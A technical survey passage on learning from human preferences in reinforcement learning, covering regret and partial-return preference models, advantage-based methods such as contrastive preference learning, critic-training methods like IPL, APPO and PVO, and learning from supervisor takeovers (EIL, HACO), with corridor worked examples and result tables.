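Knox and colleagues ask which of the two older models would let a learner recover the right behaviour if people's answers followed it exactly. They prove that the regret model would. If every possible pair of segments of some length appears infinitely often and the answers follow the regret model, any reward function that fits the answers as well as possible has the same optimal policies as the true one. The proof relies on optimal segments having a regret of exactly 0 and all others having more, so the highest-ranked segments can be used to identify which actions are optimal in each state.

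Partial return offers no such guarantee. In the earlier corridor example, adding 0.2 to every reward leaves the preferences unchanged but makes waiting better than leaving. Partial return also fails with one-step segments, because they carry no information about the discount factor.

The third concerns risk. Suppose a safe action is worth 0 and a gamble has an even chance of losing 10 or winning some amount. The gamble is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10. A person who always chooses the larger partial return ranks the win above the safe action and the safe action above the loss, whether the win is 9 or 11, so their answers can't be used to determine whether to gamble. A person who judges by regret ranks both results of the gamble above the safe action when the win is 11, and below it when the win is 9. The partial-return learner would do better if the answers were somewhat random,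 because the frequency of each choice would indicate how large the differences in return are.

### What people did

To find out which model describes people, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The subjects first learned to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each move cost one or two dollars depending on the road surface, coins added a dollar, and roadblocks subtracted one. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips from one 10-by-10 map. The researchers dropped subjects who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

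On held-out answers, the regret model had an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for random guessing. These losses mean that the typical probability assigned to the recorded answer (the geometric mean) was 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. Regret therefore predicted people's answers better than partial return, but both models left most of the variation unexplained.

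A second analysis tested the role of state values directly by looking only at pairs of clips whose partial returns differed by the same amount, either one or two dollars. People still tended to choose the clip in which the state value improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3, a pattern that partial return can't explain.

Better prediction also led to better policies when data were scarce. Knox and colleagues divided the human preferences into sets of different sizes and trained a reward function on each. With sets of about 18 to 91 preferences, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the partial return model, and with 181 or more, both always did. The setup favored partial return, because the researchers had collected a second batch of clips solely to help it. Without that batch, it did worse than a policy that moved at random.

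The van's movements involved no chance, so the study can't separate regret from the change in expected return. It gives more support to the broader claim that the values of the first and last states matter than to the specific claim that people judge decisions by their optimality. The subjects had also learned the reward in dollars beforehand, which isn't possible when a designer uses human feedback because nobody can write the reward down.

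A smaller study suggests that preferences also depend on factors outside all these models. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips while seeing each clip's total reward. In some comparisons, most of them still chose the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Clumsy movement does not necessarily lower value the way an indirect route does.

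How people compare clips also depends on the instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed some subjects the calculated regret or partial return of each clip, trained others to follow one of the models, and changed only the wording of the question for a third group. Showing the numbers brought people's choices close to the chosen model, and so did training. Changing the wording had weaker effects, significant only for some models in some settings. When subjects trained on one task moved to another, their choices no longer conformed to one of the models, possibly because they were tired. A designer can therefore choose to some extent which quantity people report. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) still treats regret and partial return as the two mainstream models.

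### When the person misunderstands the task

Regret requires the person to know what optimal behaviour looks like, a weakness that barely showed in the delivery task. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right side of a grid and wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. This person prefers clips in which the robot heads left. A learner that assumes regret and is given the true layout can explain the choice only by assigning a reward to the left edge.

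A learner that assumes people compare clips by bootstrapped return fits both a reward r and a value V, and can use V to represent a person's mistaken belief. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the fitted r is correct even when V is wrong, provided that the person's long-run preferences correspond to some reward function and the person ranks clips by the futures they imagine will follow.

Their experiment used two simulated humans on a 5-by-5 grid, one who knew about the walls and one who believed that the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the same reward from both. But without pairs of clips that end in the same state, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues used just over a third as many for an Atari game, which is a much larger problem. Pairs that end in the same state are the easiest to learn from because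 the person's value estimate cancels, and including them sped up learning.

Fitting V also protects against a wrong choice of model. If people judge by partial return, the learner can set V to zero and still recover the reward. But if people judge by regret and hold mistaken beliefs, none of the three models recovers the right reward.

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) raises a similar objection to regret and asks less of the person, who only has to guess how the current policy will continue. The method shows each pair to several evaluators and converts the share of votes into a difference in score. If seven out of ten choose the first clip, the difference is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The algorithm then updates the policy with these differences, without a reward model or a critic. It outperformed three other methods that skip the reward model in most of the robot-control and language-model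 tests, and its lead grew on longer tasks. A short segment relies more on the person's guess, while a long one requires multiplying more probability ratios together in the update. In the experiments, segments could be either too short or too long.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return, the network meant to predict rewards fits the optimal advantage instead, because both preference models compare sums over steps in the same way. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines how much harm this does.

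Using the advantage as a reward does no harm if the network learns it exactly. The best action in every state then has a reward of 0, and every other action has a negative reward. The best possible return from any state is therefore 0, which the agent achieves only by acting optimally under the original reward. In the corridor, stepping forward would have a reward of 0, and waiting would have a reward between −0.073 and −0.1, depending on the square. This is the cancelling form of reward shaping from the opening section, with the optimal value as the function Φ. It makes learning easier because the immediate reward already includes all the information about the future that the agent needs. In simulations with 100,000 computer-generated preferences, an agent learned faster from the fitted advantage than from the true reward.

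A fitted advantage has errors, though, and comparisons don't determine its overall level. Suppose the network adds 0.2 to every entry, so that in square 4 the entry for waiting is now 0.1 and the entry for leaving is 0.2. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards never leaves, because earning 0.1 per step forever is worth 1, while leaving earns 0.2 once. An agent that takes the action with the highest number still leaves.

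Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the network in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. The results differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the task should end and whether the agent could collect a positive total by looping. Extending the clips past the end of the episode with steps that carry no reward moves the level towards zero but doesn't fix it completely. Knox and colleagues warn that the agent often still learns an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of an episode.

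They consider it simpler to take the action with the highest advantage. TAMER, which Knox introduced with Peter Stone in 2009, works this way. A trainer gives numerical feedback to signal approval or disapproval, a model predicts this feedback for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The agent doesn't plan ahead, because the trainer is assumed to have already considered the consequences. In this respect, TAMER uses the feedback as something like an action value.

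COACH, introduced by James MacGlashan and colleagues in 2017, treats the same kind of feedback as an advantage over the agent's current policy. Their experiments showed that people's feedback on an action depended on how the agent was behaving at the time. A trainer may praise a small improvement at first and ignore it once it is routine. The regret model cannot capture this, because it compares every action with optimal behaviour, which doesn't change as the agent learns.

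The reassuring result for advantages doesn't extend to values. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove that if a learner attaches rewards to states, and a person compares single steps by where they lead, the learner recovers the value function itself, apart from a constant. Unlike an advantage, a value doesn't subtract the value of the state the agent was already in, so an agent rewarded with values can collect the same value repeatedly by staying put. If every step spent in square 4 earned V(4) = 1, waiting there forever would be worth 10 and leaving would be worth 1.

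The main example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with no reward, passes through a stepping stone with a reward of −1, collects a large reward at the goal, and returns to the common state. If the goal gives a reward of 20 and the agent has a 1% chance per step of getting from the common state to the stepping stone, a full circuit takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward for the stepping stone is +1 instead of −1, because people like to see the agent there, staying on it appears to earn 1 per step, against 0.21 for the circuit. The agent therefore stays and actually loses 1 per step.

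Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. They expect similar failures in realistic tasks, although they think their exact definition of the mixture is too strict to hold there.

### From optimal advantage to policy

If comparisons carry information about the optimal advantage, a learner may not need a reward model or a critic. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) turns the regret model into a loss on the policy. Its setting is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where the agent receives a bonus of −α log π(a|s) at each step for keeping its behaviour varied. The term π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and α sets the size of the bonus.

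In this setting the optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q\*(s,a)/α). For the probabilities to sum to 1, we have to divide by the total over all actions. The optimal value is defined as V\*(s) = α log Σ exp(Q\*(s,a)/α), so this total equals exp(V\*(s)/α). Therefore

π\*(a|s) = exp((Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s))/α) = exp(A\*(s,a)/α)

and, taking logarithms,

A\*(s,a) = α log π\*(a|s)

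For example, if two actions have Q-values of 0.9 and 0.81 and α is 0.1, then V\* is 0.934 and the advantages are −0.034 and −0.124. The policy takes the first action 71% of the time and the second 29%. V\* exceeds both Q-values because it includes the bonus for variety.

Hejna and colleagues substitute this expression for the advantage in the regret model. The loss for one comparison becomes

loss = −log σ( Σ₊ γᵗ α log π(a|s) − Σ₋ γᵗ α log π(a|s) )

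where σ is the logistic function and the two sums run over the steps of the preferred and the rejected clip. With clips A and B, a policy that starts by choosing at random has a loss of 0.69. An update makes it more likely to step forward in squares 2 and 3.

The substitution also determines the overall level of the advantages, because adding a constant to all of them would make the policy's probabilities sum to something other than 1. With unlimited preferences that follow the regret model, the method recovers the optimal policy. With limited data, many policies can reach the same loss, including some that favour actions no clip contains. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected clip less weight, which lowers the loss for policies that stay close to the recorded actions.

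On five of six simulated robot-arm tasks, contrastive preference learning had a higher success rate than a system that trains a reward model and then a critic. Both had one comparison for every two segments and direct access to the robot's state. With camera images, the two performed about equally well, but contrastive preference learning used less than a quarter of the parameters and trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5. The preference labels came from the advantages of a fully trained agent, so these tests assume the regret model, just as earlier tests assumed partial return. Contrastive preference learning doesn't estimate V or predict return, so it has no critic to correct.

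### Segments that hide the step that mattered

The update on the wet-floor comparison rewarded a step that the person had no opinion about. Replacing rewards with advantages doesn't remove this problem. A regret of 0.154 in clip B might come from two equally wasteful waits, or from one harmless step and one bad one, and the comparison would be the same in both cases. The identifiability theorem avoids this ambiguity by assuming that every pair of segments appears, so that overlapping segments separate the steps, but a few hundred comparisons aren't enough to do that.

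In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the damage to a mismatch between training and use. Most methods fit a network to totals over whole segments and then use it to score single actions. PAWS uses segment totals for both steps. It trains an advantage network on comparisons and sums the network's predictions over each segment to get A(segment). It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving every action in a segment the weight exp(A(segment)/λ). With λ at 0.1, the actions in clip A would have a weight of 1 and those in clip B about 0.21. The algorithm sets λ so that a chosen share of the data contributes to each update.

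The table gives average success rates in percent on ten robot-arm tasks. The method in the second row uses the same kind of network as the first but weights each action by its own predicted advantage.

| Method | 50 preferences | 500 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 51.6 | 78.2 |
| Same network type, single-step weights | 44 | 63 |
| Preference Transformer, a learned reward model | 50.1 | 73.5 |
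| Contrastive preference learning | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| Plain imitation of the data | 46.2 | 57.3 |

The fall from 78% to 63% supports the diagnosis, because only the use of the advantages differs. With 50 preferences, the lead over the best competing method is small. Ten people also labelled 50 pairs each for two of the tasks. On Door Open, the better version of PAWS succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer. On Button Press, the figures were 57% and 55%, a difference within the margin of error.

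PAWS gives every step in a clip the same weight, so it doesn't identify which step mattered. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less effective on clips with one disastrous step among many good ones. Their data suited it because each clip came from one of four policies of different skill and so tended to be good or bad throughout.

### Two actions in the same state

The ambiguity disappears when each clip contains a single action and both actions start from the same state. The value of that state then cancels:

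A(s,a₁) − A(s,a₂) = [Q(s,a₁) − V(s)] − [Q(s,a₂) − V(s)] = Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a₂)

*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) uses this step to fine-tune robot policies on human preferences. In square 3, stepping forward beats waiting by 0.09 whether we subtract the advantages or the Q-values.

Under most of the rival models, the answer about such a pair is also a judgement about Q-values, though the models make different assumptions about what happens after the step. Regret compares the two Q-values under the optimal policy. Bootstrapped return adds the step's reward to the value of the next state, which gives a Q-value based on the person's beliefs. For a one-step clip, SP3O's model uses only the Q-value of the action under the current policy. Partial return is the exception because it compares the immediate rewards, which are both 0 here.

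A comparison of this kind can therefore be used to correct a critic directly, without a reward model. If the critic rates waiting in square 3 at 0.95 and stepping forward at 0.9, a person who prefers stepping forward has contradicted its ranking. A human takeover can provide the same kind of comparison. But the comparison concerns only the difference between the two values, so it can't reveal an error such as overestimating both actions by 0.2, which leaves that difference unchanged.

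Vatsa and colleagues point out that labelling single actions is laborious, so they extend their loss to whole trajectories. They pair the steps of two trajectories in order and assume that each step of the preferred trajectory is likely to be the better one. Once the trajectories have reached different states, V(s) no longer cancels, and the action with the higher advantage may have the lower Q-value. For example, stepping forward from square 1 has an advantage of 0 and a Q-value of 0.729, while waiting in square 4 has an advantage of −0.1 and a Q-value of 0.9.

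## Fitting a value function to human comparisons

In the late 1980s, Tesauro, who was working at IBM, taught a neural network to evaluate backgammon positions from his own choices of move. *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* describes the method, which used 400 recorded games in which he played both sides. His previous network had learned from numerical scores for single moves. He argued that experts don't think in absolute scores, and that scoring all the bad moves a network needs to see would take far too long.

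In comparison training, the network receives two board positions, each the result of a legal move, and is trained to output 1 if the first is better and 0 if the second is. An ordinary network could rank the same two positions differently when their order is swapped, or rank a above b, b above c, and c above a. Tesauro prevented both errors by building the network from two matching halves. Each half reduces one board to a single number, and the output depends on the difference between the two numbers. With a logistic output unit, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with board evaluations as scores. After training, either half can be used alone as an evaluation function.

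On the largest and hardest category of positions, the new network chose the same move as Tesauro 65% of the time, compared with 58% for the network trained on scores. It needed about 300 weights instead of 8,000. It won 64% of its games against a commercial program (up from 59%) and 42% against Tesauro (up from an estimated 35%). It also made far fewer of the serious blunders that had ruined about half of the earlier network's games.

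Tesauro described the result as an absolute evaluation of the board, but he compared only moves available from the same position. These comparisons give direct evidence about the differences between those moves and none about the overall level. The training also did nothing to make the evaluation of one position agree with the evaluation a few moves later, whereas a critic trained on Bellman targets has that consistency. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) switched to this kind of training, using the outcomes of games that the program played against itself. According to *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, one purpose of the new program was to compare this approach with training on expert examples.

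Later methods are designed to train a critic whose values are consistent from one step to the next and also rank behaviour as people do.

### The reward implied by a critic

The Bellman equation computes a value from a reward. Rearranging it gives the reward that would make a critic correct:

r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γV(s′)

This is the induced reward. If the next state is random, V(s′) is an average over the possible next states. The formula resembles the advantage, but it subtracts the discounted value of the state the agent reaches instead of the value of the state it leaves.

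In the corridor, the original values imply a reward of 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for leaving square 3 and 1 for leaving square 4, which are the true rewards. Suppose a designer lowers only V(3), to 0.7, because of the wet floor. The implied reward for leaving square 3 becomes −0.2, as intended, but the one for leaving square 2 becomes 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.18, so the edited critic would be exactly right in a corridor that gives an extra reward for walking up to the wet floor.

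Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, prove that for a fixed policy, Q-functions and reward functions correspond one-to-one. In matrix form, r = (I − γP)Q, where P contains the probabilities of moving from one state and action to the next, and I − γP has an inverse when γ is below 1. The policy has to be fixed because V(s′) depends on it. If the agent tossed a coin in square 3 to choose between stepping forward (Q-value 0.9) and waiting (0.81), V(3) would be 0.855, and the same Q-value of 0.81 for leaving square 2 would imply a reward of 0.04 instead of 0.

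### Training the critic without a reward network

Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) puts the induced reward into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of a reward model's output, so the loss trains the Q-network directly. This update alternates with another that moves V towards the value of good actions in each state, using both labelled and unlabelled data. Finally, the policy learns to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those the critic rates highly. Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna and Sadigh later helped develop, removes the critic as well as the reward model.

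An example shows how this differs from training a reward model. In the earlier comparison, the person preferred the steps out of squares 1 and 2 to those out of squares 2 and 3. If all values start at zero and the learning rate is 0.4, one update changes Q for stepping forward to 0.2 in square 1 and −0.2 in square 3, the same numbers as for the reward model. But if the policy always steps forward, the next update to V lowers V(3) to −0.2. This raises the induced reward for leaving square 2 from 0 to 0.18 without any new comparison, and the preference loss then has to correct the change. Hejna and Sadigh acknowledge that the induced reward and the policy both keep changing during training, which sometimes makes IPL unstable.

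A second difficulty is that comparisons don't determine the level of the rewards, so Q can grow without limit as policy improvement pushes it upwards. IPL therefore penalizes the square of the induced reward. Without this penalty, the score on one dataset of a simulated hopping robot fell from 73.6 to 10.4, and success at picking up and placing a can fell from 57.6% to 13.8%.

If values are stored in a table and the reinforcement learning algorithm converges, IPL finds the optimal policy for the reward that best fits the comparisons under this penalty. A separate reward model with the same penalty would lead to the same policy. IPL therefore doesn't need a reward network, but it still relies on the assumption that people compare clips by their summed reward.

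The main tests used real human preferences, 100 or 500 for each of eight offline datasets of robot behaviour. IPL averaged 79.2 across the eight datasets, the same as Preference Transformer, which has over ten times as many parameters. An ordinary reward model that Hejna and Sadigh tuned carefully averaged 83.7. Most of its lead came from one hopping dataset, and its results varied more between training runs, with an average standard deviation of 8.2 compared with 4.8 for IPL.

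Both IPL and Tesauro's network assume that a single number for each option can explain all the preferences. This fails if preferences are circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), as they can be when people vote or when someone prefers whichever option is better on two of three criteria. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, define values without any such number. At each step, they compute the margin by which a person would prefer the current state and action to a random sample of the policy's own long-run behaviour. The value of a state is the expected sum of these margins from then on. In one of their tests, a simulated walker had three circularly ranked criteria, and the best policy divided its time equally among them. No reward function, including an induced one, could express those preferences.

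### APPO: a pessimistic critic for offline data

An offline agent can't find out by trial that its learned reward overrates an action. One theoretical remedy is to consider every reward function that fits the comparisons reasonably well and choose the policy that does best under whichever of them is least favorable to it. This search isn't feasible with neural networks.

*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) replaces the search with a game between a policy and a reward function. The policy is trained to outperform the behaviour in the dataset. The reward function is trained to make the policy score as poorly as possible relative to that behaviour, with a penalty for departing from the reward model that best fits the human comparisons. The penalty depends only on differences in reward between pairs of trajectories. If the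 reward model puts trajectory 1 ahead of trajectory 2 by 0.4 and the reward function puts it ahead by 0.1, the penalty for this pair is 0.3.

Their algorithm, APPO, then uses the induced reward to replace the altered reward function with the critic. The critic's loss has two parts. The first lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to those of actions in the data, much as conservative Q-learning does. The second is the penalty, computed from induced rewards. After each critic update, the policy shifts towards actions with higher Q-values.

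### The value alignment loss

In *Offline Preference-based Value Optimization*, the same two researchers, Kang and Oh (2026), propose a simpler method called Preference-based Value Optimization (PVO). They start from the observation that comparisons make a reward model accurate about differences between trajectory totals, but not about single steps. The ordinary temporal-difference loss nevertheless puts each step's predicted reward into a separate Bellman target and trains the critic to match them all.

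The value alignment loss compares totals instead. If R_Q is the sum of a trajectory's induced rewards and R̂ is the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts for it, the loss for a pair is

loss = [ (R_Q(1) − R_Q(2)) − (R̂(1) − R̂(2)) ]²

An equivalent calculation is to sum the critic's Bellman errors along each trajectory and square the difference between the two totals. Errors within a trajectory can therefore offset each other, as can errors that both trajectories share.

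The same two corridor clips show the difference. The reward model fitted earlier, which gives rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.2 for the steps out of squares 1, 2 and 3, scores the first clip 0.4 higher than the second. The table compares three critics for a policy that always steps forward.

| | Original critic | Critic that blames only square 3 | Critic that copies the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(1), V(2), V(3), V(4) | 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0.405, 0.45, 0.5, 1 | 0.767, 0.63, 0.7, 1 |
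| Induced rewards, squares 1 to 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, −0.4 | 0.2, 0, −0.2 |
| Induced total, clip 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Induced total, clip 2 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Value alignment loss | (0 − 0.4)² = 0.16 | (0.4 − 0.4)² = 0 | (0.4 − 0.4)² = 0 |
| Temporal-difference loss, summed over the four steps | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The person objected only to the wet floor, so the middle critic explains the preference better. The temporal-difference loss penalises it as heavily as it does the original critic, because the middle critic's values don't match the reward model's accidental bonus in square 1. The value alignment loss does not penalise the middle critic, but it also would not penalise a critic that put the whole difference of 0.4 in square 1 and none of it on the wet floor.

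This freedom also shrinks as training adds pairs, because overlapping segments constrain the individual steps. A critic that perfectly matched a large and varied set of pairs would reproduce nearly the same rewards as the reward model, up to a constant. Because that constant is undetermined, a PVO critic can rank actions well without giving a usable forecast of the return. Any practical advantage has to come from how an imperfectly trained critic distributes its errors. Kang and Oh hypothesize that Bellman backups amplify the reward model's errors while the new loss spreads them along the trajectory, but they don't measure the critic's errors directly.

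### The algorithm and its guarantee

PVO removes the usual way of passing predicted rewards to the critic, but it still trains a reward model first. It trains the critic only on that model's predictions, not on the human labels, so the critic can't correct a mistake in the predicted total for a trajectory. Kang and Oh report that training the reward model on 1,000 comparisons takes less than a minute, while training the critic and policy takes over two hours.

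The theoretical version of the algorithm fits the reward model to the comparisons and a transition model to the recorded trajectories. It then finds the Q-function with the lowest value alignment loss, where V(s′) is the highest Q-value in the next state. It returns the policy that always picks the action with the highest Q-value.

Kang and Oh prove that the number of recorded trajectories PVO needs grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ for APPO, where ε is the largest acceptable gap between the expected return of the learned policy and that of the best one. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many trajectories with PVO and sixteen times as many with APPO. The number of human comparisons grows as 1/ε² for both, so the improvement is only in the number of unlabelled trajectories.

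PVO's guarantee also requires a stronger assumption about the dataset, which must cover the behaviour of every policy that some candidate critic could lead to, while APPO mainly needs coverage of the best policy. When Kang and Oh put the value alignment loss into APPO and kept its alternation between critic and policy, the bound on trajectories stayed at 1/ε⁴. The faster rate therefore comes from optimising the critic in a single step, not from the new loss alone. The single-step optimisation is also why PVO needs the stronger assumption.

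The proof assumes that people compare complete episodes by total reward. Comparing by regret gives the same ranking if the episodes start from the same state, nothing is random and rewards are not discounted, which makes the assumption less restrictive. Under these conditions, an episode's regret is the best possible return minus the return it achieved. The experiments used 25-step segments, for which the two rankings can differ.

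The practical version uses the next state from the recorded data instead of a transition model. A variant that did learn a transition model performed about the same. Q and V have separate networks. The Q-network trains on mostly unlabelled pairs of recorded segments, using the value alignment loss. V trains by expectile regression, which uses a squared loss that weights errors according to their direction. PVO uses a weight of 0.7 when Q is above V and 0.3 when it is below. If the data contain two equally common actions in a state, with Q-values of 0.9 and 0.81, V settles at 0.873 instead of their average of 0.855. This moves V towards the value of the better recorded actions without using Q-values for untried actions, which are a common source of overestimation in offline training. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with each weighted by exp(10 × (Q − V)).

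### How PVO performed

This method uses the same networks and expectile regression as implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline algorithm, and differs only in the critic's loss. IQL trained on a learned reward is therefore the most informative baseline. Kang and Oh tested both on eight robot-arm tasks, with 500 and 1,000 comparisons each and five training runs per setting. A program labelled the comparisons using the true reward. They used two collections of datasets, one from the replay buffers of agents in training and one that mixed expert, partly random and fully random behaviour. The table gives the average success rate in percent over the 16 settings in each collection, with the average standard deviation across runs in brackets.

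| Method | Replay data | Mixed expert data |
|---|---|---|
| PVO | 67.6 (9.4) | 70.5 (9.9) |
| IQL with a learned reward | 56.3 (8.4) | 62.8 (6.8) |
| APPO | 55.0 (11.0) | 24.2 (8.4) |

On the replay data, PVO did better than IQL in 14 of the 16 settings. PVO averaged 66.2% with 500 comparisons, higher than IQL's 58.8% with 1,000. Preference Transformer averaged 39.8% and IPL 26.9%, though Kang and Oh took these two figures from an earlier paper instead of running the methods themselves.

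PVO's average lead on the mixed expert data is much less consistent across settings. IQL scored higher in nine settings and PVO in six, with one tie. Almost 90% of the difference in average scores comes from one task, Dial Turn, where PVO succeeded 73% of the time with 500 comparisons, compared with 14% for IQL. On three simulated walking and running tasks, PVO had a higher average return than IQL (509 versus 484), but IQL did better on Walker Walk at both comparison counts.

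PVO rarely fails on tasks where another method succeeds, and in that sense it is stable, as Kang and Oh describe it. But across repeated runs of the same task, its results vary slightly more than IQL's on the replay data and clearly more on the mixed data.

To check that the loss explains the gains, they also replaced the temporal-difference loss with it in two other offline algorithms, TD3+BC and XQL. Both improved substantially on the replay data with 1,000 comparisons. TD3+BC is an actor-critic method, so the benefit isn't limited to algorithms that resemble IQL. In all these tests the reward model learned from error-free labels, and its mistakes came from having too few of them. Errors caused by people's inconsistent answers may not average out over a segment as easily.

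### Making preferences out of Q-values

Dual-Feedback Actor (DFA) reverses the direction and uses a critic to produce preferences. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, designed it to learn from rewards and comparisons with the same policy update. For two actions in the same state, the loss is

loss = −log σ( α [log π(preferred) − log π(rejected)] )

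where σ is the logistic function, as in contrastive preference learning. A longer version compares the probabilities that the policy assigns to whole trajectories.

If the environment provides rewards, DFA also trains Q-networks in the usual way and uses them to generate more pairs. For each state in a batch from the replay buffer, DFA compares the action recorded there with the one recorded in the most similar other state. It labels the action with the higher Q-value as preferred and trains the policy on the pair.

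Khorasani and colleagues prove that this loss can lead to the same policy as SAC, the actor-critic baseline in earlier tests. If the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with β times the optimal Q-values as scores, and all pairs of actions are equally common, the best policy under this loss chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ/α). The derivation of contrastive preference learning uses the same kind of rule. If the critic's current estimates replace the optimal values, the loss gives exactly SAC's usual policy update.

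That equivalence also means that the generated preferences contain no information the critic lacked, and they may contain less. The theorem assumes that when two actions have similar values, the better one is preferred only slightly more often, but DFA always labels the higher-valued action as preferred. A gap in value of 0.001 therefore has the same effect as a gap of 10. This corresponds to an infinite β in the formula, for which the best policy always takes the highest-valued action.

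The generated pairs could still help the policy learn from the information it has. Ignoring the size of the gap limits the influence of a wildly wrong Q-value, and choosing both actions from the replay buffer keeps the policy closer to behaviour the agent has tried. In simulated control tasks, DFA matched or exceeded SAC on four robots and had smoother learning curves. It also learned to drive a car out of a valley, which Khorasani and colleagues could not get SAC to learn at all. They attribute the smoothness to the generated pairs, which may filter out noise. The SAC baseline had small networks and a replay buffer of only 20,000 transitions, where a million is common, so the results may understate how well SAC can perform.

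A second experiment used comparisons without rewards, on a five-by-five grid where 40% of moves went in the opposite direction. DFA learned faster than a system with a reward model and performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Each label in the main test was the majority vote of 500 simulated annotators, which removes nearly all the noise that a single person would add. Neither experiment combined human comparisons with rewards, although that is the main purpose of the design.

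DFA has a weakness when the critic and human comparisons disagree, because the comparisons don't change the Q-values. If the critic rates waiting in square 3 at 0.95 and stepping forward at 0.9, DFA labels waiting as preferred. A human comparison that favours stepping forward enters the same loss with the opposite sign, and equal numbers of the two pairs leave the policy choosing each action half the time. DFA generates the same wrong pair whenever those two actions come up again, unless later rewards correct the critic.

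## Reading a human takeover as a comparison of two action values

Unlike the comparisons in DFA, a supervisor's takeover can be used to change the critic's ranking itself. Suppose the agent is about to wait in square 3 of the corridor, and the supervisor overrides it and steps forward. This is a comparison of two actions in the same state, so if the human's action was the better one, then

Q(3, forward) > Q(3, wait)

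If the program also records what the agent would have done at each step while the human was in control, a takeover of 20 steps gives 20 comparisons. The supervisor doesn't have to watch clips or answer questions.

A takeover is weaker evidence than the inequality suggests, because a person may notice a mistake without being able to correct it. *RLIF* (2023) allows for this by simulating supervisors that choose actions with one policy and decide when to take over with a separate value function, which may be much better than the policy. In *Q-OIL* (2026), Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues had eight people supervise simulated robot arms and scored the actions with a trained reference critic. The critic rated the human's action higher than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Methods that train a critic on takeovers usually treat the human's action as better every time.

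### Learning from takeovers and from their absence

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which also learns from the stretches when the supervisor does nothing. A supervisor who leaves the car alone presumably finds its driving good enough, even if they would have driven differently. In EIL, Q is a cost, so lower is better, and each part of the record constrains Q relative to a threshold B.

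| Part of the record | Constraint | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's steps well before a takeover | Q ≤ B | max(0, Q − B) |
| Agent's last steps before a takeover | Q > B | max(0, B − Q) |
| Human's steps | Q(human's action) < Q(any other action) | sum over other actions of max(0, Q(human's) − Q(other)) |

Each loss is zero when its constraint holds and otherwise grows in proportion to the violation. But the losses don't enforce the strict inequalities, so a critic that gave every action the value B would also have a loss of zero. In practice, training has to avoid that solution.

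Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short manoeuvres using a weighted sum of features such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. They marked the last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. They mainly compared EIL with HG-DAgger, which imitates the human's corrections and discards the rest of the record. On a sharp right turn, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions after 560 steps, including 223 by the human, while EIL needed 1,120 steps, including 311 by the human. But HG-DAgger's steering was about 60% jerkier, probably because it had mostly seen abrupt recoveries. These real-car results come from one supervisor and one corner. In simulation, EIL did better than HG-DAgger for the same number of steps.

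Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Expert Intervention Learning*, a longer account of the method, that EIL's Q does not satisfy the Bellman equation. The value of one state does not affect the value of the state before it. EIL assigns blame to the steps before a takeover only because the designer chose to mark 15 of them.

The supervisor's consistency matters more than the choice of window. In a car-racing game where a simulated supervisor gave very different scores to states that looked alike, EIL learned quickly at first but then plateaued. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) uses EIL's way of marking bad states but not its imitation learning, on the grounds that ordinary drivers don't intervene consistently enough.

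### HACO and the agent that seeks takeovers

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, used Bellman backups where EIL uses a fixed window. Their method, HACO, learns to drive without any reward from the environment. At each step of a takeover, the critic's loss includes the term

Q(s, agent's action) − Q(s, human's action)

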